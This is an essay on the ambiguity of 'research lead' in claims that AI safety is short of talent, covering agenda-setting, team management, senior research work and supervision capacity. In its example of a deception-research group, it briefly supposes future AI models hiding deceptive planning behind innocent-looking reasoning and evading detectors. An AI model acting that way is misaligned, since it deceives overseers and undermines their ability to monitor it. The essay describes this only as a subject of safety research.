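# What "research lead" means in claims about AI safety talent shortages

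## What "research lead" has meant in AI safety

In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, "research lead" is a common name for someone who takes charge of research. The term often appears in complaints about hiring. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan call the research lead "one of the key talent bottlenecks in AI safety", meaning roughly that the field could do more if it had more such people.

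Readers of a claim that AI safety is short of research leads can't tell from the claim alone what kind of person is missing. "Research lead" could mean someone who decides what a group should work on for the next several years, the supervisor of six junior researchers, an experienced scientist who needs no supervisor, or the founder of a new research organization. A funder who wanted more of these people would spend money differently in each case, for example on PhD places, management training, or seed grants.

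Gleave and colleagues define their term a few paragraphs later. Other shortage claims switch between several kinds of person without making the switch clear. MATS, a mentorship program that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and attributed much of the hiring problem to a lack of senior people who can supervise juniors. MATS reported that organizations therefore hire people who need little supervision, typically "senior researchers who can set research agendas, and operate autonomously". Supervising others, setting an agenda and working independently are different abilities, and many people have one without the others.

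Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, is even vaguer about the shortage. She told Business Insider in mid-2026 that METR could raise the money to grow many times over but that the supply of talent was holding it back. METR had 35 staff at the time and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). In that account, Barnes says there are too few researchers but doesn't specify what kind.

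### The field and its employers

The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety technical research*, describes the technical side of the field as a search for ways to stop AI systems from behaving dangerously. Empirical researchers run experiments on current models, for example to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability or how it works internally. Theoretical work consists of proofs, formal frameworks and careful argument about systems that nobody has built yet.

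AI safety researchers work at companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research, universities such as MIT, Cambridge and Berkeley, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). 80,000 Hours estimates in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand in 2025. When the field was small, whoever had the idea for a project probably also found the helpers and the money, so "research lead" could loosely cover all of that without much confusion. Using the phrase that loosely is confusing now that the field is larger and its jobs are specialized.

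### Leads and contributors

Much of the current usage goes back to two pieces of career advice. Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021) answered questions from people who wanted to work on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. Charlie Rogers-Smith's longer guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), copied Shah's description of the available jobs almost in full.

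In that account, a research lead proposes research projects and leads them. A research contributor works on a team that carries out projects other people proposed. Leads add value mainly by choosing good projects, while contributors add value mainly by executing projects quickly.

Leads and contributors need different skills. An empirical lead needs moderate programming skill, strong knowledge of alignment and machine learning, and strong research taste, which Rogers-Smith defines in a footnote as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing. An empirical contributor needs strong programming skill but only moderate taste and knowledge of alignment. Theoretical leads spend their time thinking and writing, and they need even better taste because they get so little feedback from reality. Jobs for theoretical contributors barely existed. As of May 2022, the guide identified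 only one employer, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

The line was drawn here because, as far as Shah and Rogers-Smith could tell, people with PhDs filled the lead roles. DeepMind required a PhD for its Research Scientist job but not for its Research Engineer job, although people in either job could lead a project if they persuaded a manager and some collaborators. Other employers had no such rule, but most of the people who ended up choosing projects there had PhDs. According to the guide, this is because a PhD teaches research skills that are hard to learn in other ways. It also gives a count, from April 2022, of ten people without PhDs who were doing lead work and seemed clearly worth funding.

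It is unclear how much the PhD itself contributes. A reply to Rogers-Smith, *What's the causal effect of a PhD*, accepts that leading alignment research and holding a PhD are correlated, but asks whether the degree improves anyone's taste. People with good taste may simply be more likely to do PhDs. For the meaning of "research lead", it matters more that Shah and Rogers-Smith drew the distinction to tell students how to prepare. A split by training suits that purpose but is a poor way to count vacancies, which they were not trying to do.

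Rogers-Smith keeps Shah's caveat that choosing projects and executing them can't be fully separated. Leads still need some skill at execution, and contributors still have to choose how to move a project forward, such as what to try next when an experiment fails. He adds that the boundary between researcher and engineer was dissolving at Anthropic and OpenAI, which cared less about the PhD as a signal and whose research depended more on large-scale engineering than on novel directions.

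This definition does not include managing people. The guide mentions mentoring only for professors, whom it treats as leads who take on graduate students and teach classes in addition to pursuing a research agenda.

Research leads also differ in the scope of what they lead. In the job descriptions, they lead a project. Rogers-Smith later advises anyone who can become "a research lead who can set good, novel research agendas" to do so, and gives Paul Christiano and Chris Olah as examples. A research agenda is bigger than a project. It is a connected set of questions and methods, with a reason to think that answering the questions would reduce risk from AI. Olah's work on interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing, became a line of research that many others now follow. Many competent researchers propose good projects throughout their careers without ever starting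 a line of research like that. Both groups are research leads by the guide's wording, but there could easily be a shortage of one and a decent supply of the other.

Gleave and colleagues took the term from Shah and used it in the broader sense. Their research lead generates and filters research ideas, decides how to respond to results, and is distinguished by being very good at developing agendas. They think this typically takes about five years to learn. They list people management and entrepreneurial ability as other skills in high demand, so the term should not cover managers or founders. But the PhD graduate they hope for has a distinctive research direction and can "ultimately supervise junior researchers to work on" it, so they do expect a lead to grow into supervising others.

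### When the lead is also a manager

80,000 Hours says that becoming a research lead means "proposing projects, managing a team and setting direction", while a contributor concentrates on carrying out the research. It added managing a team to the older definition, which the page's writers must have known because Shah reviewed the page and Rogers-Smith helped with it.

It is unclear whether a research lead must do all three parts or only one. If all three are required, a scientist with an excellent agenda and no staff doesn't count, and neither does a good manager running somebody else's program, so few people qualify and a shortage is easy to find. If any one is enough, the pool is much larger and the claim of a shortage may be false.

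80,000 Hours makes a second shortage claim on the same page, where it lists the difficulty of getting a job "due to a shortage of managers" among the career's drawbacks. This looks like a shortage of leads under another name, since the page's definition of a lead includes managing a team. However, the page's test of fit for becoming a lead is almost entirely about getting into a PhD program. The benchmark for a top-20 program in machine learning is roughly one first-author workshop paper and one third-author paper at a major conference. It doesn't include management experience, so a student who wanted to help with the shortage of managers would work on publishing papers instead of learning to manage.

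80,000 Hours separated the roles again in a newsletter piece, *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, after a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS. The piece describes research management as a substantial bottleneck and lists the lack of executives and the lack of founders separately. It also says that a great research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. If that is right, someone who has never proposed a research project can relieve the shortage of managers, which is a problem for the combined definition.

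The two ideas can appear in the same text. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, describes the technical shortage as one of senior researchers who could mentor juniors, "e.g., as research managers". It later agrees with Kidd that a research manager need not be a great researcher, which separates two groups that the earlier passage treats as one. The word "research" is uncertain as well as "lead", since the review cautions that posts about hiring often don't define it. Writers usually mean technical research, but may sometimes include legal or policy research.

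"Research lead" is also used as a rank. *AI safety researcher career review*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a path whose eventual aim is to become "a research lead overseeing safety research". On this path, researchers direct the program, engineers build the systems it needs, and the lead holds the most senior position.

### What employers put in the advertisements

Individual job advertisements are more precise than career guides, because an employer has to know what it is hiring for. But the same title can mean quite different work at different employers.

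FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute that Gleave co-founded, advertised on April 24, 2026 for a *Research Lead* (2026) to develop an agenda, build and lead a team to pursue it, and still write code and run experiments. The lead could also direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers who extend the agenda. Pay was $170,000 to $270,000. No PhD was necessary, but candidates should have led a team or mentored junior researchers, so the job required the people management that Gleave's essay treats as a separate skill. FAR.AI said the job would not suit anyone who preferred solo research. It directed people without leadership experience to its *Research Scientist* job, which involves taking ownership of existing agendas.

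FAR.AI has also advertised for a Head of Engineering Research to manage and coach the leads of its research teams and hold them accountable for progress. The person in that role does some of the managing that a lead might otherwise do alone.

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific direction comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses nearly the same title for a different job. Its *AI Safety Research Lead* works within an existing agenda, leading key projects, finding weaknesses in the agenda, proposing improvements and helping set priorities. LawZero requires a PhD and at least four years of leading AI safety projects, but does not list managing staff among the responsibilities. A survey of unfilled "research lead" posts would count the FAR.AI and LawZero jobs equally, even though a good candidate for one might not suit the other.

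At AI Safety Camp, which brings people together to work on research projects, a research lead runs one short project. This role is much less senior than the FAR.AI job, but someone who had held either could honestly put "research lead" on a CV.

The meaning of "research manager" is no more consistent. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) talks to the program's fellows and their mentors, gives feedback on papers, and makes sure each project has a workable plan. MATS asks for two to five years of experience, which can be in research, project management or coaching, and pays $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety* also works with fellows and mentors. Applicants for one *Research Manager, AI Safety* post are told they "won't set research directions or objectives; mentors and fellows own that".

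Another employer wants nearly the opposite from its *Research Manager*. This person is a senior researcher who can help the team get past hard technical problems, manage its members and hold them accountable, and connect the director's strategy to their daily work. An executive coach could plausibly get the MATS job but would not get this one. A report that research managers are hard to find therefore means something very different depending on which of these jobs the employers had in mind.

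Some job titles don't make this distinction. Rogers-Smith noted that DeepMind distinguished scientists from engineers, while OpenAI and Anthropic called everyone "Member of Technical Staff". FAR.AI now uses that title too, and says that its scientist and engineer roles overlap significantly. METR was recently hiring a "Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics" at $402,048 to $578,583, according to a hostile blog post by Ottenheimer (2026), *METR DFIR Role*. The title doesn't show whether the hire chooses the investigations or carries them out. The pay doesn't show this either, since the bottom of METR's range is about $130,000 above the top of FAR.AI's range for a research lead.

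Employers also look for people who would count as research leads under some definition without using the phrase, so counting job titles would miss them. AISI's *Research Director* leads 10 to 30 people and sets their vision, standards and talent strategy, which fits the 80,000 Hours definition well. The Center for AI Safety's *Senior Research Scientist* (2026) takes ownership of ambitious open problems, runs experiments on language models and sees the work through to publication. Shah's definition would probably include that job, but the 80,000 Hours definition might not.

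### Four roles

Writers and employers have mostly used "research lead" to refer to four roles. One person can hold several of these roles at once, as FAR.AI's research lead does, and people in small organizations often have to.

- An **agenda-setter** decides which research questions a group pursues over years, and why they matter.
- A **team manager** supervises researchers: assigns their work, gives them feedback, and is responsible for their output and development.
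- A **senior individual contributor** is an experienced researcher who carries out hard projects with little supervision and manages nobody.
- An **organization founder** creates a new body, raises its money, hires its first staff and answers for its survival.

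## Setting a research agenda and doing senior research work

Agenda-setters and senior individual contributors can both do their jobs without managing anyone, and employers often treat the two roles as one. The clearest difference is how far ahead their decisions apply. In a group that studies how to detect deception in language models, the longest-term decision is to spend the next several years on deception and to look for signs of it in a model's internal activity instead of in what the model writes. A shorter-term decision is which project to do next, which might be training a model to lie so that there is something to test a detector on. The most immediate decision is which experiment to run today.

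A senior individual contributor can be excellent at choosing projects and experiments without ever making the long-term decision, which is the agenda-setter's job.

In *My research process*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, similarly divides research judgment into tactical and strategic taste. Tactical taste covers choices such as how to design an experiment or read a plot, where feedback usually comes within minutes or days. Strategic taste covers the choice of a problem or major direction, where feedback can take months or years. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure research taste in language models, describes strategic taste as "picking what mountain to climb on". When thinking about jobs, it helps to split strategic taste further into choosing the next project and choosing the long-term problem.

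### The agenda-setter

An agenda-setter has to understand every step from a research result to a safer AI system well enough to see where the plan might fail. Rogers-Smith, in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, calls this "end-to-end thinking on AI alignment" and considers it a high bar. For the deception group, the argument might be that future models could write innocent-looking reasoning while planning something else, so people will need a detector that reads internal activity. That detector would have to keep working on models that have learned to evade it. Any of these steps could be false, so the agenda-setter should know which is weakest and make sure some project tests it.

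This work produces a research agenda, with a rough order for tackling its questions and some way to tell whether the research is succeeding. Other people also have to take up the agenda, because otherwise it guides only one person's work.

Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a decision of this kind. His team moved from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering neural networks to more practical work that it could check against measurable tasks on current models. The people and their skills presumably stayed much the same, but the team now judged projects by different criteria.

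Agenda-setters usually fail slowly. A group can publish careful papers for three years on a question whose answer makes no AI system safer, and each paper will look like progress at the time. Some agenda-setters keep pursuing a direction after the evidence no longer supports it, while others change direction so often that nobody finishes anything.

If the agenda-setter leaves, most work continues that month. The contributors finish their experiments, and the group has probably already planned the next project. But a year later, a surprising result might cast doubt on the plan, with nobody left who can explain why the group adopted it.

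### The senior individual contributor

A senior individual contributor needs technical depth and good judgment about projects and experiments. The group gets finished work that less experienced people would have abandoned or got wrong.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) examines this judgment closely. The study recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to attempt AI research tasks by designing experiments for a coding agent to carry out. The strongest experts started by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. They also typically changed one thing at a time. Under the same conditions, Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment and tended to bundle several training runs into one. Someone with the strongest experts' habits can work alone for months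 with less risk of mistaking noise for a real result.

Senior individual contributors tend to fail more visibly than agenda-setters do. Their projects stall, or other teams can't reproduce their results. They can also do excellent work on a question that has stopped mattering, since it may be nobody's job to tell them. When one leaves, the hardest project stops immediately, and junior colleagues lose the person they asked for help when a training run behaved strangely. The group knows what it has lost, so it can write a fairly precise job advertisement.

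AI models now do part of this work better than people. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the best model that Jaffe and Sherburn tested, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In another experiment, which Anthropic published in August 2026, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for reducing known alignment failures such as deception, and the best methods from AI agents beat theirs.

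Eight hours is very short for research, and in both experiments somebody had already chosen the problem and a way to score the answers. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop. Based on these results, I think the remaining value of senior hands-on researchers is probably mostly in problems that nobody yet knows how to score.

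### Why "works independently" fits both

"Works independently" means that a person needs no supervisor. This is true of most agenda-setters and every senior individual contributor, so it doesn't establish what the person decides. A more useful test is how many other people would be doing different work next month if this person changed their mind about what matters. That would be most of the group for an agenda-setter, but possibly nobody for a senior individual contributor.

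Some people who set research agendas aren't very independent in the everyday sense. A theorist may be excellent at explaining which questions matter and still rely on colleagues to run every experiment. An employer who screens for independence could reject the theorist and hire a superb experimentalist who has no view about where the field should go.

FAR.AI's advertisement for a *Research Scientist* combines the two roles. The scientist should take ownership of existing agendas and explore novel directions "where there may be unclear markers of progress", and may bring new alignment ideas. Someone who only took ownership of existing agendas, but did it very well, would be a senior individual contributor, while exploring novel directions could grow into agenda-setting. FAR.AI may be happy with either kind of researcher.

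"Research taste" causes the same confusion when it appears as a job requirement. Nanda calls taste a key differentiator he looks for in researchers, and his definition covers every open-ended decision in a project, including how to present the findings. OpenAI wants "quantitative taste" from applicants for *Researcher, Alignment Science*, a hands-on job that involves training and debugging large models. An employer looking for taste might want someone to pick good experiments or someone to redirect the work of 20 people.

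Tests of AI models suggest that these abilities can occur separately. Jaffe and Sherburn include the choice of problem in their definition of taste, but they fix the problem in advance and measure only how well models choose and interpret experiments. A model could therefore rank first without being good at choosing problems. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so the tasks probably can't identify people who open up new lines of research.

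In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a different gap. They had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals using literature published through 2025, then compared the proposals with papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched the human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches and research plans. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a direction into an approach, which is some evidence that the longest-range choice isn't always the hardest.

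However, their benchmark rewards proposals that match what a research community went on to do. Joining a direction that hundreds of people already follow is much easier than starting one, and a researcher who was several years early would score badly. Still, expert reviewers who didn't know where the proposals came from rated the unmatched ones lowest, so it would be too generous to treat those as neglected breakthroughs.

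### Why good agenda-setters are hard to recognize early

An experimentalist may see hundreds of results in a year, but someone who commits to a new research direction every three years sees only about three outcomes in a decade. Those outcomes are unreliable evidence of how well the person chooses directions, because a good direction can fail through poor execution or bad luck. Early publications don't add much evidence, since a student's supervisor often chose the problem.

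Confidence is also a poor guide. Nanda writes that people generally reach conviction "far before they reach the level of having correct intuitions". Some conviction helps researchers get through the setbacks of a long project, so an employer can't simply avoid confident candidates.

Experienced researchers also disagree about which ideas are good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge AI-written proposals. Before any discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, about what chance would give. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, after which agreement reached 68% on judgments they were strongly confident in. At every other confidence level, before or after discussion, and for strongly confident judgments before discussion, agreement was between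 42% and 59%. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others from different views on whether a technique would work.

These figures may make the problem look worse than it is. All the proposals came from the same AI system, so many pairs may have been close in quality, and the judges had six months to four years of AI safety experience. Estimated agreement was 77% in the final set of comparisons, which Baig and colleagues limited to confident judgments with a large difference in score, so researchers can probably tell a very good proposal from a poor one. But the proposals were for single projects, and an agenda is harder to judge because its value depends on many projects that nobody has designed yet.

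Ideas can also seem better before anyone tries them. *rTaste* (2026) describes work by Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers carried them out.

This limits what employers can learn from a hiring process. FAR.AI's process for research scientists includes a 72-minute programming test, interviews and a paid work trial of one to two weeks. The trial could show a lot about how someone chooses experiments, and perhaps something about how they choose projects, but it is far too short to show whether a three-year research direction was wise.

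### How many agenda-setters a group needs

A good agenda contains more work than one person can do. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* describes the company as one team working on "just a few large-scale research efforts". If a nine-person group with one agenda grows to 27, it will need more contributors, more supervision and probably more senior individual contributors, but it may not need a second agenda-setter.

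The number of agenda-setters an organization needs depends more on how many separate research directions it pursues than on its size. FAR.AI had just over 30 staff at the time of its advertisement and deliberately spread its work over several areas, including deception, robustness and explainability. It could easily need more agenda-setters than a much larger organization that pursued one approach.

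Even when a group works on a single problem, someone has to keep everyone from trying the same approach. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine AI agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents made faster progress and reached a better result when each started from a different research direction. Without assigned directions, they soon settled on a few methods. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, starting the agents from human researchers' ideas brought no improvement, so variety may matter more than expert guidance. Assigning people to different approaches is a choice about projects, which a senior individual contributor could make without changing the agenda.

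Wen and colleagues also write that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". A team in that position needs people to carry out research more than it needs new agendas. The field as a whole could still be short of agenda-setters, even at its current size, if most of its exciting directions were the wrong ones to pursue.

### A nine-person group, organized in two ways

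Suppose the deception group has nine people, four of whom each hold one of the four roles. The organization founder raised the money, hired the first staff and answers to the funders. The agenda-setter chose to look for deception in models' internal activity. The team manager supervises five research contributors. The senior individual contributor has the hardest project, building a detector and testing it on models the group has trained to lie.

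One week the detector identifies 96% of the lies in a test. The senior individual contributor is suspicious and runs it on a model writing fiction, where the statements are false but nobody is being deceived. The detector flags nearly all of them, because it has learned to recognize invented statements, not deception.

The senior individual contributor chose that day's experiment and now proposes the next project, a set of test cases that separates lying from storytelling. The agenda-setter has to decide whether the problem is an ordinary setback or a sign that internal activity doesn't differ between lying and storytelling, in which case the group may need another approach. Two contributors were writing a paper based on the detector, so the team manager finds them new work and helps them deal with the disappointment. The founder tells the funders that the main result will be late.

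Suppose that one person holds all four roles and the other eight are research contributors. This has advantages while the group is small, because nobody has to explain the agenda to the manager or the budget to the agenda-setter, and a change of direction takes an afternoon. But the same person has to think of the fiction test, run it, reconsider the agenda, look after the two contributors and call the funders. If the group gets the good score during a month of fundraising, nobody may run the test, and the group may publish a false result.

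A departure also affects the two groups differently. If the senior individual contributor leaves the first group, the detector project stops, but the agenda and funding survive. The second group's contributors would at once lose their direction, supervisor, best experimentalist and link to the funders if their only lead left.

Both groups might say they need another "research lead". In the first group, a recruiter can ask which of the four jobs needs filling. The person running the second group may picture a copy of themselves, and such people are very hard to find. A team manager might free up half of that person's week, and a senior individual contributor could take over the detector. Neither hire would need to be able to set an agenda.

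### What happened when industrial laboratories split the roles

Industrial laboratories have separated management from senior technical work since about the middle of the twentieth century. They did this with a "dual ladder", which added a second series of promotions for technical staff and promised them the same rank and rewards as managers. *Exploring the Dynamics of Dual Ladders* (Katz, Tushman and Allen, 1990) explains that the best pay and status had gone to managers, so good scientists and engineers left research for management jobs that they didn't want and sometimes did badly.

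Many companies didn't keep the promise. Promotion to management usually brought more staff and influence, while promotion on the technical ladder brought more freedom to choose one's own work but often less influence over other people's. Some scientists ended up on projects with little connection to what the company was doing. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier writer who described the technical ladder as a "parking lot" for bright people with more ideas than the company could use.

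The technical ladder therefore rewarded independence without necessarily giving anyone the power to set an agenda. Katz and colleagues also note that the title "Department Head" clearly conveyed success, while the titles "Senior Researcher" and "Lead Engineer" were more ambiguous. One major company dealt with this by making the people at the top of its technical ladder vice presidents.

Companies also used the ladder as a place for unsuccessful managers and as a consolation prize for people passed over for management. *The dual ladder* (Allen and Katz, 1985), a working paper published in a journal the following year, examined whether the system motivated people. A passage quoted in *Dual Ladder Delusion* (Delay, 2006) describes how companies applied strict promotion criteria for the first few years, then rewarded loyalty instead of technical contribution.

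Allen and Katz surveyed nearly 1,500 engineers and scientists in nine US organizations, according to the abstract of the published study, though Delay puts the number of respondents at 2,157. Delay reports that 32.6% preferred to advance in management, 21.6% preferred to advance on the technical ladder, and 45.8% preferred interesting projects, whether or not a promotion came with them. Older respondents were especially likely to prefer projects, although Allen and Katz (1991), in *The treble ladder revisited*, acknowledged that a survey at one point in time can't separate the effects of age from differences between generations. These results give AI safety employers a reason to doubt that a grander title will attract or keep senior individual contributors if the work is dull.

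Katz and colleagues also followed staff at one large research site for five years. They were particularly interested in "gatekeepers", well-connected people who brought in technical knowledge from outside and spread it among their colleagues. Fifteen project supervisors were gatekeepers, and all but one of those who were promoted went into management, which left the technical side short of people who could have connected it to the rest of the company. Of the 18 engineers in the analysis who rose on the technical ladder, only one had worked for a gatekeeper.

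Among the same 18 engineers, those who had talked more with departments such as marketing and manufacturing before promotion received better ratings for their technical work five years later, with a correlation of 0.66. This is a tiny sample from one site, and Katz and colleagues warn that their results may not apply elsewhere.

Anthropic has tried a different split in its interpretability work. In an older advertisement, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, the company said that leading the research, engineering, project and people management of a larger team was too much for one person, so it preferred to pair a technical lead with a team manager. The more recent advertisement pairs the manager with an "individual contributor research lead" and names Chris Olah as the team's research lead. The manager handles careers, performance and recruiting, but works with the research lead on direction,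 project planning and hiring. This gives a researcher with no staff a say in what other people work on, which many scientists on the industrial technical ladder never had.

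## Managing a research team and founding an organization

Team managers and organization founders create jobs for other people, unlike agenda-setters and senior individual contributors. Founders set up the organizations that employ researchers, and most junior researchers can't start work unless someone has time to supervise them.

### What a team manager does

A team manager has to know what each person is working on, notice when a project is going wrong, and say so early enough for the team to change course. In the nine-person deception group, the manager might meet with each of the five contributors every week and ask what result would make them change their plan. The manager also deals with personnel problems, such as a contributor close to burning out, or two who both expect to be first author on the same paper.

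The group gets more finished projects from this and, after a year or two, contributors who need less help. Some of them become senior individual contributors or managers. A busy group can easily neglect contributors' growth because it doesn't appear in any paper.

Some managers fail by being too agreeable. *About my Job*, an account of research management at MATS in 2025, warns that a lot of support and too little criticism early in a project can lead a junior researcher into uninformative experiments. Other managers make all the decisions themselves, so their contributors never learn to make them. Managers can also have too many people. Jump (2012), in *Small, medium or large*, repeats a story about the head of a very large genomics group who liked a younger scientist's idea at a conference and invited him to join the lab, not realizing he was already a member.

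If the manager leaves, experiments continue for a few weeks because everyone knows their current task. Then someone else has to take over the weekly meetings. In the deception group, that person would probably be the agenda-setter or the senior individual contributor, who would lose research time. The group would also be unwise to hire anyone junior until it had a new manager.

### Supervision as a capacity limit

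Suppose a field has *M* managers, and each can supervise *k* people well. The number of people who can have good supervision at the same time is at most

*k* × *M*.

If 10 managers can each supervise five people, there are places for 50 people. An eleventh manager adds five more places. Someone who sets a research agenda but manages nobody adds no places, although a better agenda might make the work of all 50 people more valuable. A senior individual contributor adds one worker without taking up a place.

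This is only an upper limit. If employers can fund only 30 posts or find only 30 suitable people, an eleventh manager would not add any contributors. The managers may also need managers. If each manager supervises five people, 10 managers would need two more above them, so the field would need 12 managers to supervise 50 contributors.

Promoting a contributor to manager opens more places than hiring a manager from outside the field. The new manager can supervise five people and also frees up a contributor's place, which makes six openings, or five if the new manager still needs supervision. However, the new manager gives up the research they would have done as a contributor.

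The number of people a manager can supervise, *k*, depends mostly on the manager's time. Suppose a manager works 40 hours a week, spends 16 on their own research and eight on recruiting and planning, and needs three hours for each person they supervise. The remaining 16 hours are enough for five people. If the manager's own research grows to 24 hours, only eight hours remain, which is enough for two people, so the organization could lose three places without anyone leaving.

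The number of researchers one person can manage also depends on how closely they direct the work. A manager who designs every experiment might manage three researchers, while one who reads a proposal every six months and decides whether to continue funding it could oversee dozens.

### How many people one person can supervise

Biology labs are a useful comparison because their heads usually supervise people and do research themselves. *Research groups* (Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker, 2015) reports group sizes collected from 398 heads of UK biology groups. The average group had 7.3 members including the head, and the others were mostly PhD students and postdocs. The largest group had 31 members, but most had fewer than 10.

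A group of twice the size published only about 48% more papers. Poor supervision in large groups could explain this, but Cook and colleagues found that a simple straight line fitted the data about as well as more complicated curves:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the head).

Each extra member was associated with about two more papers, whether the group was small or large. Cook and colleagues conclude that large groups publish less per person mainly because the head contributes the most and even a large group has only one. By this equation, eight people would publish about 23 papers as one group with a head and seven members, and about 32 as two groups, each with a head and three members.

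The heads of large groups may be unusually good at running them, so this doesn't mean that anyone could supervise 30 people. Papers are also a poor measure of whether a student got good supervision. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that appointing more heads would probably lower their average quality.

Other studies disagree about the effect of size. The Pipette Gazette's *How Big Is Your Lab?* (2015) describes research by Christopher Liu in which the average lab had about five postdocs, three graduate students and two technicians, and the gain from each extra person shrank as labs grew. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a literature review, includes 12 papers on research teams that reached at most one overall conclusion. Three found larger teams more productive for their size, three found them less productive, and three found no difference.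 Two found that medium-sized teams did best, and one was unclear.

Supervision is for more than output, so what happens to trainees also matters. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) combined mentoring and publication records for 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It counted trainees as surviving in academia if they trained at least one person of their own within 25 years, which is roughly a measure of who became a supervisor. In the 1990s, the survival rate was 30% to 40% lower for trainees from the largest quarter of groups than for those from the smallest quarter. Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers* reports a range of 38% to 48% from the later, published version of the study, for the 1980s to 1995.

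Mentors' limited attention is a plausible reason. In large groups, trainees who stayed in academia had usually written more papers with their mentor than those who left, while small groups had no noticeable gap. Roberta Sinatra, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025) that trainees in large groups compete for the mentor's time. But some of those who left academia presumably went to good research jobs in industry. Those who stayed after training in a large group also tended to have more trainees and more citations than those who stayed after training in a small one.

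Large groups can produce more supervisors in total despite a lower survival rate. If a mentor has four trainees and half of them become supervisors, that mentor produces two. A mentor with 12 trainees and a survival rate 35% lower produces about four, but about eight trainees don't become supervisors, compared with two in the smaller group. Applicants might object to that trade, but a field with many applicants and few managers might accept it.

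Typical teams in ordinary workplaces are similar in size to the biology labs. Harter's *Span of Control* reports data from the polling company Gallup in which the median US manager has five or six direct reports. The mean was much higher, at 12.1 in 2025, because a minority of managers have very large teams. Almost all managers also did some work of their own, which took a median of 40% of their time. Managers who spent more than that were less engaged in their jobs, especially if they had larger teams. These figures cover every kind of workplace, and Gallup sells the assessments that Harter recommends for choosing managers, but the pattern is consistent with the limits on a research manager's time.

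AI might raise or lower *k*. Fortune (2026) describes companies giving each manager more people, partly because AI can handle scheduling, summarize performance reviews and monitor timelines. If AI cut the eight hours of recruiting and planning in the example to two, the manager could supervise seven people instead of five. But if contributors used AI agents to run many more experiments, checking each person's work might take four and a half hours a week instead of three, and the manager could supervise only four.

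Five or six seems a reasonable value of *k* for someone who supervises research and also does some. Larger groups exist, but postdocs often do part of the supervising in them, so group size overstates how many people one person can supervise.

### Different jobs called "research manager"

The formula assumes that one person provides all the supervision a researcher needs. In practice, employers divide that work in different ways, and "research manager" can refer to any of these jobs:

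- A **line manager** has formal responsibility for staff, including hiring, performance, promotion and dismissal.
- A **research supervisor** judges the science, such as whether an experiment can answer the question and what to try next.
- A **support manager** helps researchers plan, meet deadlines and solve practical problems, without directing the science.

University supervisors usually judge the science and take at least some responsibility for the student's progress. At MATS, mentors supervise the research and research managers mostly provide support. *About my Job* describes a weekly meeting of about 30 minutes with each junior researcher, plus roughly an hour of follow-up. This time covers goals for the next week, comments on drafts, preparation for mentor meetings, and help with job applications or reimbursements. The writer also sometimes advised on research direction, and notes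 that other research managers at MATS divide their efforts very differently.

Anthropic's research manager for interpretability is mainly a line manager who also oversees the team's execution. The advertised salary is $340,000 to $425,000. When Anthropic (2026) listed the job in April, it had no open research manager positions on the team but was hiring more engineers and scientists. Unfilled management posts don't seem to have been holding this team back, at least at that time.

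In European universities, "research manager" can refer to a different job. The European project Cardea found that research managers earned an average of €37,600 and described theirs as an "in-between role" without a clear definition. Midlands Innovation's *PRISMS Research Enablers* (2022) compares similar university staff, who coordinate doctoral training centers and large research programs, to the chief operating officer of a small business.

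Each researcher needs both line management and research supervision. If different people provide them, the organization can take only as many researchers as the group with less capacity can handle. For example, 10 research supervisors who can each take five people have room for 50, but four line managers who can each take 10 have room for only 40. A fifth line manager would make room for 10 more researchers, while an eleventh research supervisor would make room for none.

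A support manager can add places by freeing a supervisor's time. In the earlier example, the supervisor spent three hours a week on each person. If one of those hours goes on planning and practical problems, a support manager could take it over, and the supervisor's 16 hours would be enough for eight people instead of five. Two such supervisors would gain six places between them. At the hour and a half per person described in *About my Job*, one support manager could support all 16 people in 24 hours a week.

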